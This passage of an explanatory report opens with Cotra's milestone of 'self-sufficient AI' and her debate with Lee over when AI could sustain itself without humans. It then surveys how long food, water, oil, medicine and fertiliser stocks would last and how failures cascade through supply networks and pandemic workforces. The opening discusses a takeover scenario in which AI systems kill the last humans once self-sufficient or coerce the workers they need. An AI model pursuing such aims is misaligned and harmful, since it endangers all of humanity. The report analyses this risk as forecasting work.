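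Human extinction would leave no workers to maintain the machines that AI runs on, so AI's dependence on those workers gives people some protection. In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone, self-sufficient AI, for the point at which this protection would disappear. Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power supply, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power stations and data centres to survive, and to grow it would also have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make chips and construct buildings to house them. Over longer periods it would need to find new materials and cope with hazards such as solar storms.

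AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last humans, or they would die out too. Cotra stresses that they could take over the world earlier, while still relying on people for physical work, so she does not think safety measures can wait until AI is self-sufficient. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether it is, because people would still be doing odd jobs throughout the system and it would be unclear how much those jobs mattered.

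In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path into three thresholds, applied to one part of the economy at a time. AI reaches "adequacy" when some output would continue without any humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Farming has not reached even adequacy, since tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle without people. Cotra thought AI research was close to adequacy and might reach supremacy within several years. She expected the resulting systems to learn physical work quickly, after which automating AI production would mostly require building enough robots.

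### The Cotra–Lee debate

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, expects all this to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, he and Cotra give their forecasts and say what evidence would change their minds.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI becomes self-sufficient | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance of never |
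| What mainly holds robots back | Their ability to control their bodies | Hands, durability, repairs and cost |
| Evidence for an earlier date | Machines of any kind taking over more steps in making chips, power and robots | Fast growth in cheap, reliable humanoid robots, even clumsy ones |
| Evidence for a later date | No progress in general-purpose robots, or little new automation | Better robots in general but few humanoid ones |

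Lee is sceptical because he has watched working prototypes spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small robots delivering lunches on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have them. Waymo's driverless cars now work well, but the company will need years to build enough of them and win approval to run them. Humanoid robots are harder still, because they must handle objects without crushing them and work for years with few repairs. Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these may be of little use mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful without better bodies.

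They disagree less about the speed of growth once it starts. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. If growth started from a single machine, the number of robots would double every four to nine months on average, which is faster than Forethought's initial rate for robot-run factories. Lee accepts that manufacturing follows fairly predictable trends once it is under way, but he doubts that a suitable robot will exist soon and that it will be cheap and reliable enough.

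Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on what individual workers know about particular machines. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, since chip plants can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. She also thinks AI will become good enough at learning by trial and error to work out what it was never taught. Her answer is more convincing for chip plants than for the thousands of less profitable companies that supply them, where she relies on general-purpose robots being able to do almost any job.

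Cotra and Lee also interpret partial automation differently. Cotra would count specialised machines as progress towards self-sufficient AI, because each one reduces the number of people AI needs. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and keep hiring people for the rest, since a person who carries parts or fixes breakdowns is often cheaper than a robot that can do everything. In that case, robots could multiply for years without AI becoming self-sufficient. He thinks humanoid robots are the better warning sign, because they could do the remaining work.

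As an alternative to robots, Cotra can imagine very capable AI directing laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological replicators. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find some solution, but thinks developing it could take decades.

Cotra and Lee's most useful disagreement is about how many people AI would need along the way. Cotra thinks it plausible that a few thousand people, alongside millions of robots, could one day sustain a large AI population. She warns that AI systems might then be able to coerce or recruit everyone they needed. Lee thinks the number would remain far higher, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be there when a machine breaks. Cotra wants researchers to map every step in the production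 of AI, count the people each step requires, and track the total from year to year.

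## What do eight billion people need to stay alive, and how long would stocks last?

A person who drinks nothing usually dies within about three days to a week, and sooner in great heat. People survive longer without food. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 drank water and lived for 46 to 73 days. They were young men, and small children or people who were already ill would probably die sooner. Even a poor diet can keep people alive for many months, though hungry people often die of infections before they starve.

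Some people also need regular treatment to stay alive. Someone with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, usually dies within days to a few weeks of their last dose. Patients with kidney failure who rely on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, live for about a week on average after their last session. Each session uses more than a hundred litres of purified water. Roughly nine million people have type 1 diabetes and four million are on dialysis, so if all of them died, the toll would be less than 0.2% of humanity. To kill a tenth of humanity, failing services would almost certainly have to leave people without safe water or enough food.

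When taps run dry, few people die of thirst, because most can reach a river, a pond or a well. The greater danger is disease from dirty water. Cholera, for example, can kill an untreated adult within a day.

### Behind the tap and the shop

Most piped water needs electric pumps. Under a design standard that ten American states and Ontario share, last revised in 2022, water systems should store about one average day's use, or less if they have backup power. Treatment works also need chemicals such as chlorine. The American Trucking Associations, a trade group, estimated in 2006 that US works received these every one to two weeks and would run out of drinkable water two to four weeks after lorries stopped. Towns whose water flows downhill from a reservoir can manage longer without power, and a power failure may not affect the water supply of a village with a hand pump.

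The same trade group expected serious food shortages in shops within about three days. It had an interest in showing how much the country needs lorries, but the estimate is plausible because supermarkets keep little stock in the back room and restock constantly. Panic buying could empty them sooner. Shops depend on refrigerated warehouses, mills and farms, and farms depend on suppliers of seed, diesel and fertiliser. Households keep some food, but there are few good measurements of how much. In March 2025 the European Commission urged people to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours.

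Lorries and tractors run mostly on diesel, which refineries make from crude oil. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mainly rich oil-consuming countries, requires its members to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. In March 2026 it estimated its members' emergency reserves at about 1.8 billion barrels, including government stocks and those that companies must hold by law. The world would use that much in about 17 days.

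How long medicine stocks would last depends heavily on national law. Since 2021 France has required manufacturers to keep two months' supply of the medicines it considers most important, and Finland requires between three and ten months' supply of many essential ones. Insulin lasts only about a month outside a refrigerator, so a long power failure could ruin even a large stock.

Nearly all these chains need electricity, which is also the hardest of these supplies to store. In 2018 the International Hydropower Association estimated that the world's pumped-storage plants, which pump water uphill and let it run back through turbines, could hold up to 9 terawatt-hours. The research group Ember puts world generation in 2024 at about 31,000 terawatt-hours, so these plants hold about two and a half hours' worth when full. Batteries add a little. The IEA estimates that ordinary hydropower reservoirs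 hold about 18 days' worth when full, but much of the world isn't connected to them by power lines. In those places the main reserve is fuel, such as coal stored at power stations.

### Days of cover

Days of cover are the number of days a stock would last at the normal rate of use with no resupply. The grain figures in the table come from *World Food Situation* (2026), the monthly grain brief of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026), a joint publication of ten international bodies that track crops and prices.

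| Stock | Days of cover | Scope | Kind of figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in pumped storage | 0.1 | Global | Calculated maximum | Hydropower Association, 2018, and Ember, for 2024 |
| Treated water | 1 | Part of the US and Canada | Design standard | Ten-state standard, 2022 |
| Food in shops | About 3 | National (US) | Trade group's estimate | American Trucking Associations, 2006 |
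| Food at home | 3 | European Union | Recommended minimum | European Commission, 2025 |
| Oil, emergency reserves | 17 | Global use, members' stocks | Calculated | IEA, March 2026 |
| Oil, importing countries | 90 days of net imports | National (IEA members) | Legal minimum | IEA rule, current in 2026 |
| Important medicines | 60 | National (France) | Legal minimum | French rules, 2021 |
| Essential medicines | 90–300 | National (Finland) | Legal minimum | Finnish law, 2008 |
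| Wheat, maize and rice | 259 | National (China) | Calculated from forecast | AMIS, September 2026 |
| All cereals | 118 | Global | Calculated from forecast | FAO, November 2026 |

These figures measure different things. A legal minimum may be lower than the real stock, or higher if companies ignore the law, and a recommendation shows only what officials would like people to have. The stocks that would last longest are also the furthest from the people who need them. Grain in a silo has to be milled, baked and delivered before people can eat it, so a city could go hungry in a week while its country still had months of wheat.

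### What 118 days of grain means

The stocks-to-use ratio is the stock at the end of a season divided by a year's use. In November 2026 FAO forecast a ratio of 32.4% for the close of the 2026/27 seasons, so the cover is

0.324 × 365 = 118 days

In December FAO raised its forecast of cereal stocks by about five million tonnes to a record 979.9 million, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона* (2026). The forecast includes wheat, rice and coarse grains such as maize and barley. The increase equals less than a day of normal use.

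Normal use includes a great deal that nobody eats. OECD's *Cereals*, a ten-year outlook from an organisation of mostly rich countries, projects that by 2035 people will eat 40% of the world's cereals and animals 34%, with biofuel and industry taking most of the rest. The food share is slightly lower today. If all the stored grain went to people, and they ate as much of it as usual, it would last about

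118 ÷ 0.40 = 295 days

This is too optimistic because it assumes that people also keep eating their usual meat, milk and eggs, which would become scarce once animals lost their grain.

A harsher calculation has everyone living on stored grain alone. Divided among 8.3 billion people, 979.9 million tonnes is 118 kg each (the match with the 118 days is a coincidence). A kilogram of grain holds roughly 3,500 kilocalories. Malmquist, Ahlgren and colleagues, in *Nutrient supply and adequacy of macro- and micronutrients from Swedish agricultural production* (2026), use an average need of 2,350 kilocalories a day in normal times, which is probably a little high for a younger world population. The grain would then last

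118 × 3,500 ÷ 2,350 = 176 days

or about 150 days if 15% of it spoiled or went to waste, close to the OECD estimate of cereal losses. World stocks could therefore keep everyone alive for roughly five or six months, if people could share them perfectly.

As long as harvests continue, the grain that animals eat, about a billion tonnes a year, is a larger reserve than the grain in store. FAO expects a world harvest of three billion tonnes in 2026, enough energy to feed everyone for almost a year and a half. Most of the grain that could be diverted from animals to people is coarse grain. FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025) puts the share of coarse grain eaten by people in 2025/26 at only 15%, and the share eaten by animals at 59%. Using this reserve would mean slaughtering many animals early and persuading people to eat maize, barley and sorghum in places where few now do.

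An adequate diet must supply nutrients as well as energy. Malmquist and colleagues calculated what Swedish farms and fisheries could provide if the country kept the cereals it normally exports. Output in 2024 would have covered 122% of the carbohydrate that Swedes would need in a crisis and 171% of the protein, but only 77% of the fat and about half of the iodine. Vitamins C and D would also have fallen short. These gaps would harm people slowly. Scurvy, for example, typically appears one to three months after someone stops getting vitamin C. The calculation assumes that farmers still have their usual fuel, fertiliser and electricity. If output fell by 40%, it would cover only 73% of the carbohydrate needed.

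### Who holds the grain, and when

The world average doesn't show that grain stocks are very unevenly distributed. AMIS publishes forecasts from three bodies, with and without China, that can be used to calculate how many days stocks of wheat, maize and rice would last.

| Forecast for 2026/27 | World | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAO and AMIS | 121 days | 259 days | 81 days |
| US Department of Agriculture | 102 days | 233 days | 63 days |
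| International Grains Council | 103 days | 248 days | 61 days |

China has about 17% of the world's people and, on the first forecast, 48% of these stocks. The other two forecasts put its share of stocks at slightly more than half. China doesn't publish the size of its state reserves, so all three bodies have to estimate it. If China kept its grain at home, the rest of the world would have enough for two to three months at normal use, instead of four.

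An importing country depends mainly on what exporters can spare. For coarse grains, FAO compares the stocks of eight major exporters with the total they use and export in a year. It forecast that stocks in 2025/26 would be 12.9% of that total, or 47 days' worth, about half the world figure for the same crops. Only 17% of the world's cereal production is traded internationally, according to the OECD, but some countries rely on that trade for most of their bread.

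Grain stocks can rise because exporters have trouble shipping their crops. FAO expects world cereal stocks to grow by 1.8% in 2026/27, largely because Russia and Ukraine are struggling to export their wheat. That wheat raises the world's stocks-to-use ratio even though it isn't where people need it.

How long stocks would last also depends on the date of the disaster. AMIS explains that world stocks are generally the sum of what each country has left at the end of its own marketing year. Those years end on different dates, usually just before a main harvest, when stores are near their lowest. The world therefore normally has more grain in store on any given day than the published total. A country with one harvest a year and 118 days of cover just before it would have about 480 days right after an ordinary harvest, falling by one each day until the next.

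Northern silos would be full if a disaster struck in November, but a disaster that stopped the harvest in late summer would be much more dangerous. The United States and China grow 54% of the world's maize and harvest most of it in autumn. India and China grow 52% of the world's rice, and their largest rice harvests also come late in the year. If farmers missed a planting season, the shortage would appear only months later, when the crop should have been ready.

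### Bread from natural gas

Grain stocks only have to last until the next harvest, but the size of that harvest depends heavily on nitrogen fertiliser. Plants need nitrogen to make proteins. Air is 78% nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are bound in tight pairs that plants cannot break. Bacteria in the roots of beans and clover can split these pairs, and until the 20th century farmers got nitrogen for their crops mainly from these plants, manure and mined nitrates.

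Factories now do the same job with the Haber–Bosch process, usually starting from natural gas, which is mostly methane. Steam first strips the hydrogen from the methane, and a second reaction with steam yields more:

CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

The hydrogen then combines with nitrogen from the air to form ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Combining nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia requires an iron catalyst, a temperature of roughly 400–500°C and a pressure of at least 100 atmospheres. Much of the ammonia then reacts with carbon dioxide to make urea, a solid that is easy for farmers to store and spread. Natural gas provides both the hydrogen and most of the heat, so a gas shortage quickly causes a fertiliser shortage. China makes much of its ammonia from coal instead.

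The claim that synthetic nitrogen feeds half of humanity comes from tracing nitrogen through the food supply. The energy and environment scholar Vaclav Smil estimated that around the mid-1990s about three-quarters of the nitrogen in people's dietary protein came from cropland, either directly or through animals that ate crops. The rest came from fish and grazing land. Roughly half of the nitrogen in crops came from synthetic fertiliser, so the share of dietary protein that depended on it was about

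0.75 × 0.5 = 0.38

or close to 40%. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues updated the estimate in 2008, when fertiliser use had grown, and arrived at 48% of the world's population.

Field trials provide a separate check. On some experimental farms, researchers have left plots without fertiliser for decades and compared their harvests with those of fertilised plots nearby. In a 2005 review of such trials, W. M. Stewart and colleagues attributed 40–60% of yields in the United States and England to fertiliser. This figure includes the effects of phosphorus and potassium as well as nitrogen, so it supports the estimate only roughly.

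Half of humanity would not starve as soon as fertiliser factories closed. The estimate assumes today's diets and farming methods, which both waste a lot of nitrogen. An adult who needs 50 g of protein a day, the figure Malmquist and colleagues use, needs about 8 g of nitrogen. For 8.3 billion people that comes to 24 million tonnes a year, but farmers spread about 110 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen. Most of the difference washes away, escapes into the air, or goes into animals and uneaten food. Soils also keep some nitrogen from earlier years. With less meat and more careful farming, people could manage on much less fertiliser, but these changes would take years and a shortage can arrive within one season.

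### Shared reserves for oil, none for fertiliser

Governments founded the IEA in 1974, after an Arab oil embargo, to share oil in an emergency. Its reserves of 1.8 billion barrels are small compared with total world use, but they could in principle replace a plausible loss, such as a tenth of the world's oil supply, for more than five months. In practice, pumps and pipelines limit how quickly oil can leave storage. Much of the reserve is also crude oil, which can't fuel lorries if the refineries have stopped.

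No comparable international system exists for fertiliser, as the political commentator Zaid Belbagi pointed out in 2026 after the Strait of Hormuz closed. About 30% of the world's traded fertiliser normally passes through the strait, and FAO expects world output of nitrogen fertiliser to fall in 2026, largely because of the closure. AMIS includes a fertiliser outlook in its market reports, so Belbagi overstates the gap a little when he writes that there is also no multilateral monitoring. Some countries, including China, keep their own fertiliser stocks, but importers without them have no agreed claim on anyone else's.

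The case for a shared fertiliser reserve is stronger than the slow effects of a shortage suggest, because fertiliser that arrives two weeks after a crop needed it may be of little use until the next season. Storage would be expensive, since ammonia is toxic and has to be kept cold or under pressure, and urea cakes if it gets damp. The reserve would also have to be near the fields before planting began. Grain stocks provide some of the same protection, but they can make up for a poor harvest only once.

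### Equipment that takes years to replace

Stocks give people time to make repairs, but some repairs take much longer than any stock in the table would last. Replacing a large power transformer is the usual example. These transformers raise the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances with little loss, and lower it near where people use it. One can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build most to order for a particular site, so a spare from elsewhere often doesn't fit.

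The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported that in the second quarter of 2025 American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. In February of that year the IEA reported waits of up to four years for large transformers and said waiting times had almost doubled since 2021. The 128-week wait, the shortest of these, is more than seven times as long as the 118 days that the world's grain stocks would cover.

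Most of that time is spent waiting in a queue, because demand from new power lines, wind farms and data centres has outgrown the factories' capacity. If a country lost a handful of transformers, manufacturers could move its order to the front and grid operators could reroute power in the meantime, so the disruption would be shorter than order times suggest. If hundreds failed at once, it could last much longer than order times suggest, because manufacturers couldn't put every buyer first and their factories need electricity too.

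## How does one failure spread through supply chains and services?

A factory can stop because one part is missing, even if it has power, staff and nearly all its materials. Its customers may then run short, and so may theirs. This is a cascading failure, in which the failure of one system causes failures in others that depend on it. How far it spreads depends largely on substitution, the replacement of a missing input, supplier or route with another. Larger stocks delay the point at which people notice the failure.

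### Four firms in a row

In a hypothetical supply chain, a plant makes plastic resin, a firm moulds the resin into lids, a company uses the lids to seal jars of jam, and a shop sells the jam. An accident cuts the plant's output by 10%.

If every input is indispensable, each firm can produce only as much as its scarcest input allows:

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …)

Here x is the amount of each input the firm has, and a is the amount it needs to make one unit. Economists call this a Leontief production function. The lid maker can make only 90% of its usual lids, so the jam maker can seal only 90% of its usual jars, however much fruit it has, and the shop gets 10% less jam. The jam can't be sold without a lid, even though the lid may account for only a hundredth of its price.

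Now suppose that each firm can make up 60% of any shortage, perhaps by buying from someone else. It then passes on only 40% of the loss it receives, and the loss after n steps is

10% × 0.4ⁿ

The lid maker loses 4% of its output, the jam maker 1.6% and the shop 0.64%. The loss fades like an epidemic with an R below 1. But most firms have several customers. If every firm had five customers that relied on it, each customer's loss would still be smaller than the supplier's, but their combined loss would be twice the supplier's.

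Stocks determine when the loss arrives. If the lid maker receives 10% less resin than it needs, it takes the missing tenth from its stock each day, so ten days' stock lasts a hundred days. When that runs out, it cuts production, and the jam maker begins to use up its own stock of lids.

| Firm | Loss if every input is indispensable | Loss if firms replace 60% of each shortage | First shortfall with ten days' stock each | First shortfall with one day's stock each |
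|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resin plant | 10% | 10% | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Lid maker | 10% | 4% | Day 100 | Day 10 |
| Jam maker | 10% | 1.6% | Day 200 | Day 20 |
| Shop | 10% | 0.64% | Day 300 | Day 30 |

The last two columns assume that every input is indispensable. If the resin plant takes 60 days to repair, firms with ten days' stock never have to cut output. If firms hold only one day's stock, the shop has been short of jam for a month by the time the plant recovers. If the plant stops completely, shortages develop ten times as fast, and the shop runs out of jam after 30 days if firms hold ten days' stock, or after three days if they hold one.

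Losses also spread from buyers back to suppliers. A jam maker without lids buys less fruit, so fruit growers lose sales even though their farms are fine. Substitution can move a shortage instead of ending it. In the model of world food trade in *Conditional effects of cross-product substitution on systemic risk* (2026), a country that runs short of one food first draws on its reserves and then turns to similar foods, which spreads the shortage to them. Strong demand can also reduce output later. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), which models the British economy under lockdown, describes an industry that eventually produced less when demand stayed normal than when it fell, because it ran out of a critical input sooner.

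### Networks that depend on each other

The four firms form a simple chain, but many services depend on each other in both directions. Power stations need computers to control them, for example, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this kind of dependence mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in Nature in 2010. Their model has two networks of equal size. Links join the nodes within each network at random, and every node also depends on one partner in the other network.

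The cascade starts when some nodes in one network fail, along with their partners in a second network. The first network breaks into pieces, and the nodes outside its largest piece stop working. Their partners then fail too, which breaks up the second network. That cuts off more nodes in the first, and the process continues until no more nodes fail.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, a the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. For a single network,

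P = p(1 − e^(−aP))

and for two interdependent ones,

P = p(1 − e^(−aP))²

If nothing fails at the start, p is 1, and the single-network equation is the same as the final-size equation for an epidemic, with a in place of R0. The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the largest working piece. Interdependent nodes need such a link in both networks, so the term is squared.

The square changes how the system fails. The table gives the solutions for very large networks with four links per node.

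| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |
| 50% | 40% | None |
| 70% | 9% | None |
| 75% | None | None |

The single network shrinks gradually to nothing. The interdependent pair still has more than a third of its nodes working when 38% fail at the start, but none when 39% do. In general, the pair collapses once p falls below 2.4554/a, whereas a single network lasts until p falls to 1/a. The number of nodes still working would therefore give an operator little warning that the pair was about to collapse.

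In a single network, a few nodes with many links make random failures less harmful. But when two networks depend on each other, a well-connected node may rely on a partner with hardly any links, and it fails when that partner does. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, among interdependent networks with the same average number of links, those with very uneven connections were more vulnerable.

This model omits important features of real infrastructure. Its nodes have no batteries or spare generators, so they fail the moment their partners do. If few enough nodes have partners, the collapse becomes gradual again. The model also ignores how electricity flows. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, 2014) compared it with three models based on the physics of power grids. Closer links between power and communications usually made the grid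 less vulnerable, probably because better information helps operators contain a fault. They made it more vulnerable only in the most extreme case, where any communications failure immediately caused a grid failure. Mutual dependence can therefore cause a sudden collapse but doesn't always do so, and the 39% in the table is not an estimate of where a real grid would fail.

### What 91,595 Hungarian firms show

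Economists can now study the same problem with real trade records. In *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022) used anonymised value-added tax data to map who bought from whom among 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017. They then simulated the failure of each firm in turn, tracing shortages down the supply chain to customers and lost orders up it to suppliers.

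Their economic systemic risk index is the share of national output affected by one firm's failure if nobody replaces what it sold or bought:

ESRI = Σ sᵢ(1 − hᵢ)

where sᵢ is firm i's share of all sales in the network and hᵢ is the share of its normal output that it can still produce.

The risk was concentrated in a few firms. The failure of any one of 32 firms, 0.035% of the total, would affect about 23% of national output. Only 165 firms would each affect more than 1%, and the median firm would affect less than two millionths of output. Size was a poor guide to which firms were among the 32. About two-thirds of them depended so heavily on one another that the failure of any one would stop the rest. The others, some of them small, supplied this core and would have posed little risk if they had sold to different customers.

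These results depend on which inputs a firm can do without and how easily it can find another supplier. In the main version of the model, firms that make physical things can't work without physical inputs, but can manage for a while without services such as consulting. Trading and service firms have no indispensable inputs. The larger a supplier's share of its market, the harder it is to replace. Diem and colleagues also ran the simulation with other assumptions.

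| Assumption | Firms in the top group | National output each one affects |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 32 | 23% |
| Makers of physical goods need every input, including services | 47 | 23% |
| Every firm needs every input | 66 | 42% |
| No input is indispensable | No such group | Much less |
| Main version, but market share does not make a supplier easier to replace | 743 | 30% |
| Every firm needs every input, and market share does not make a supplier easier to replace | 8,079 | 53% |

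Every row uses the same trade data. The number of dangerous firms changes especially sharply, rising from 32 when suppliers can be replaced to 743 when they cannot.

Other models are just as sensitive to whether firms can substitute inputs. *Combined climate stress testing of supply-chain networks and the financial system* (2025) simulated the effect of carbon prices on a national network of firms. When firms could freely substitute one input for another, total output losses ranged from 1.7% at €10 a tonne to 12.3% at €200. When essential inputs were irreplaceable, losses jumped from about 3% to more than 50% at a price of €30.

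The simulated size of a cascade also depends on which firms count as substitutes for a failed supplier. Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026), in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, simulated about 77,000 firms in the car industry under two rules. The loose rule let a customer switch to any firm that shared a product with the failed supplier, even if the customer had been buying a different product. The stricter rule required the new firm to make something similar to the missing product. When a major firm failed, cascades were four to five times as large under the stricter rule, although the factor ranged from 1.2 to 18 in alternative versions. The stricter rule is more realistic, but the data named the product on only 6% of supply links, so the team had to infer the rest.

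Asking people who know the industries can improve such models. For their model of the British lockdown in *In and out of lockdown*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) used a survey of industry analysts on which inputs were essential to each industry in the short term. They argue that standard production functions, at least in their simplest forms, don't describe substitution between inputs well enough for such a crisis.

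The 2011 earthquake in Japan provides a rough check on the Hungarian model. Rolf and colleagues cite an estimate that the earthquake lowered Japan's economic growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points, and that the loss would have been 0.21 points without supply links between firms inside and outside the disaster area. The links therefore more than doubled the damage, but the loss was still far smaller than the 23% that the model attributes to the failure of a single firm. The comparison is loose, since one figure measures a year's growth and the other the output affected while nobody replaces the failed firm. Still, it suggests that the model's figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

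The Hungarian model leaves out imports, and its steps don't correspond to days or weeks, so it can't estimate how quickly a failure would spread. Supply networks also change constantly. Of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016, only 20 were still in the top group a year later. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner, 2026) cites evidence that about 55% of supply links disappear within a year. In its simulations of parts of the Hungarian and Ecuadorian economies, swapping suppliers was enough to reduce average systemic risk by 16–50% while keeping firms' output close to its original level. The paper doesn't count the cost of these changes or address why firms would agree to them, but the result suggests that much of the risk isn't necessary for production.

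### When substitutes fail together

A customer with two suppliers can usually cope if one fails, but may have to stop if both do. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) illustrates this with a small network in which losing either supplier reduces output by 40%, but losing both reduces it to zero.

Fialkowski and colleagues looked for the same effect in tax data from Ecuador, using two million random pairs of firms. For most pairs, the damage from a joint failure was close to the sum of the separate damages. For 0.14% of pairs, it was more than four times the sum, mainly because the failures left customers with no alternative supplier. Even so, most of these pairs had little effect on the economy, and across all pairs the extra damage averaged less than 1%. They call their results an upper bound because they had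 no data on inventories or on how quickly firms find new suppliers.

Two unrelated accidents are therefore unlikely to cause a much larger joint loss. A severe epidemic would be different because it would take workers from competing suppliers at the same time. Firms that normally replace one another could all be short of staff, so a model based on single failures would understate the damage.

### Workers as the missing input

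Diem and colleagues hold labour constant, which is reasonable for a bankruptcy or a fire but not for an epidemic. Skilled workers are often harder to replace than materials, and a service may need a minimum number of them to run.

Suppose a control room needs four of its six trained operators each day. If each operator has a 20% chance of being absent, independently of the others, the room is understaffed about 10% of the time. If the chance of absence doubles to 40%, the room is understaffed about 46% of the time. Real operators share a room, so they don't fall ill independently. One infection can send a whole shift of power workers into quarantine, according to *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, a study by Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED).

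The clearest recent example comes from American meat plants, where people work close together on production lines. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* (Henry, Bulut and colleagues, 2025) reports that COVID-19 cut US livestock processing by up to 45% early in the pandemic. By September 2021, nearly 100,000 workers in meat plants, other food factories and farms had tested positive, probably an undercount. The disruption also spread back to farms. Livestock farmers lost animals, and the dairy industry threw away 2.5% of federally regulated milk, up from the usual 0.2–0.5%.

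The damage over all of 2020 was much smaller. The value of American meat, milk and egg production was 9% below pre-pandemic forecasts. Mulhall and colleagues estimated that total US agricultural production fell by 2.6% and that the national shortage of farm labour was 1.9%. Americans had less choice of meat for a while, but there was no famine. The closures show that an epidemic can quickly disable one crowded stage of a supply chain, but that a rich country can cope when the disease kills few people of working age and other foods remain available.

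### Could fear alone stop essential services?

A deadlier disease might keep many healthy people at home. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) argues that this could cause a society to collapse. Most people can shelter from an epidemic only if others keep delivering food, water, power and law enforcement. If too many of these workers die, fall ill or refuse to work, some households run out of what they need and have to go out to find it. They spread the disease, which disrupts services further and frightens more workers.

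In their view, this could happen even if the true risk of infection was low or the number of cases was already falling. Workers would act on the danger they perceived, including the risk of taking a deadly disease home to their families. Misinformation could therefore do some of the same damage as the disease. If this argument is right, more people could stop working than the disease infects or kills.

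The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 in West Africa provides some support. Liberia recorded roughly 11,000 cases among more than four million people, or about one person in 400. Mulhall and colleagues cite a finding that the country's rice yields nevertheless fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts, largely because people feared infection. Fear evidently reduced farm work far more than illness itself did. But most of the rice still grew, even though Ebola killed a large share of those who caught it. Liberian farming also relied much less on machines and specialised staff than a power grid does, so these percentages can't be applied directly to a grid.

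It is hard to predict how many people would stay away from work. Surveys are weak evidence because respondents are only imagining an outbreak and don't face letting down colleagues or losing wages. COVID-19 doesn't settle the question either, because it killed fewer than one in a hundred infected people of working age, and workers might behave very differently if a disease killed one in three of those infected.

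Gopal and colleagues have identified a plausible mechanism, and evidence from Liberia shows that part of it is real, but they have not shown that it would lead to collapse. Workers would still have reasons to work, since they need food and water, and employers can offer higher pay, safe transport or better protection. Whether these incentives would be strong enough probably depends on how soon workers have good reason to feel safe.

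### Respirators for vital workers

Gopal and colleagues' main remedy is protective equipment that workers can trust. Disposable N95 masks should block 95% of small particles, but the researchers cite tests in which the masks stopped 79–90% of coronavirus particles when people wore them correctly and 57–86% when they wore them loosely. Elastomeric respirators, which are reusable, rubber-like masks with replaceable filters, protect better, as do powered respirators that blow filtered air into a mask or hood.

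Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many of these better respirators the United States would need in the first three months of an extreme pandemic, and how many it could find quickly. Many of the inputs were uncertain, so they gave each of those a range and ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges. They put the number of vital workers at 27 million, with a 90% range of 14 to 48 million.

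| Better respirators in the United States | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for all vital workers | 33 million | 16–65 million |
| In national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 million | 0.86–2.7 million |
| In stockpiles, factories, shops and private workplaces together | 7.1 million | 4.2–12 million |
| Needed to keep producing protective equipment | 270,000 | 110,000–660,000 |
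| In national stockpiles alone | 440,000 | 210,000–670,000 |

The stockpiles hold fewer than one respirator for every twenty needed. Even if officials could collect every respirator from businesses that don't need to stay open, they would have only about a fifth of the number needed. The finding of a shortage seems robust, because even the lowest estimate of need exceeds the highest estimate of supply. The exact figures are less certain, because some stock estimates rest on hospital surveys from 2012 and 2015, and the count of vital workers depends on which jobs a country could suspend for three months.

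The last two rows are more encouraging. National stockpiles could probably protect the people who make and distribute respirators and those who supply them with power and communications. These workers could then produce equipment for everyone else, but other vital workers would need a different form of protection until it arrived.

Mulhall and colleagues therefore propose five measures for a country that enters a pandemic unprepared.

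- Move suitable respirators from businesses that can close to vital workers, starting with those at the greatest risk.
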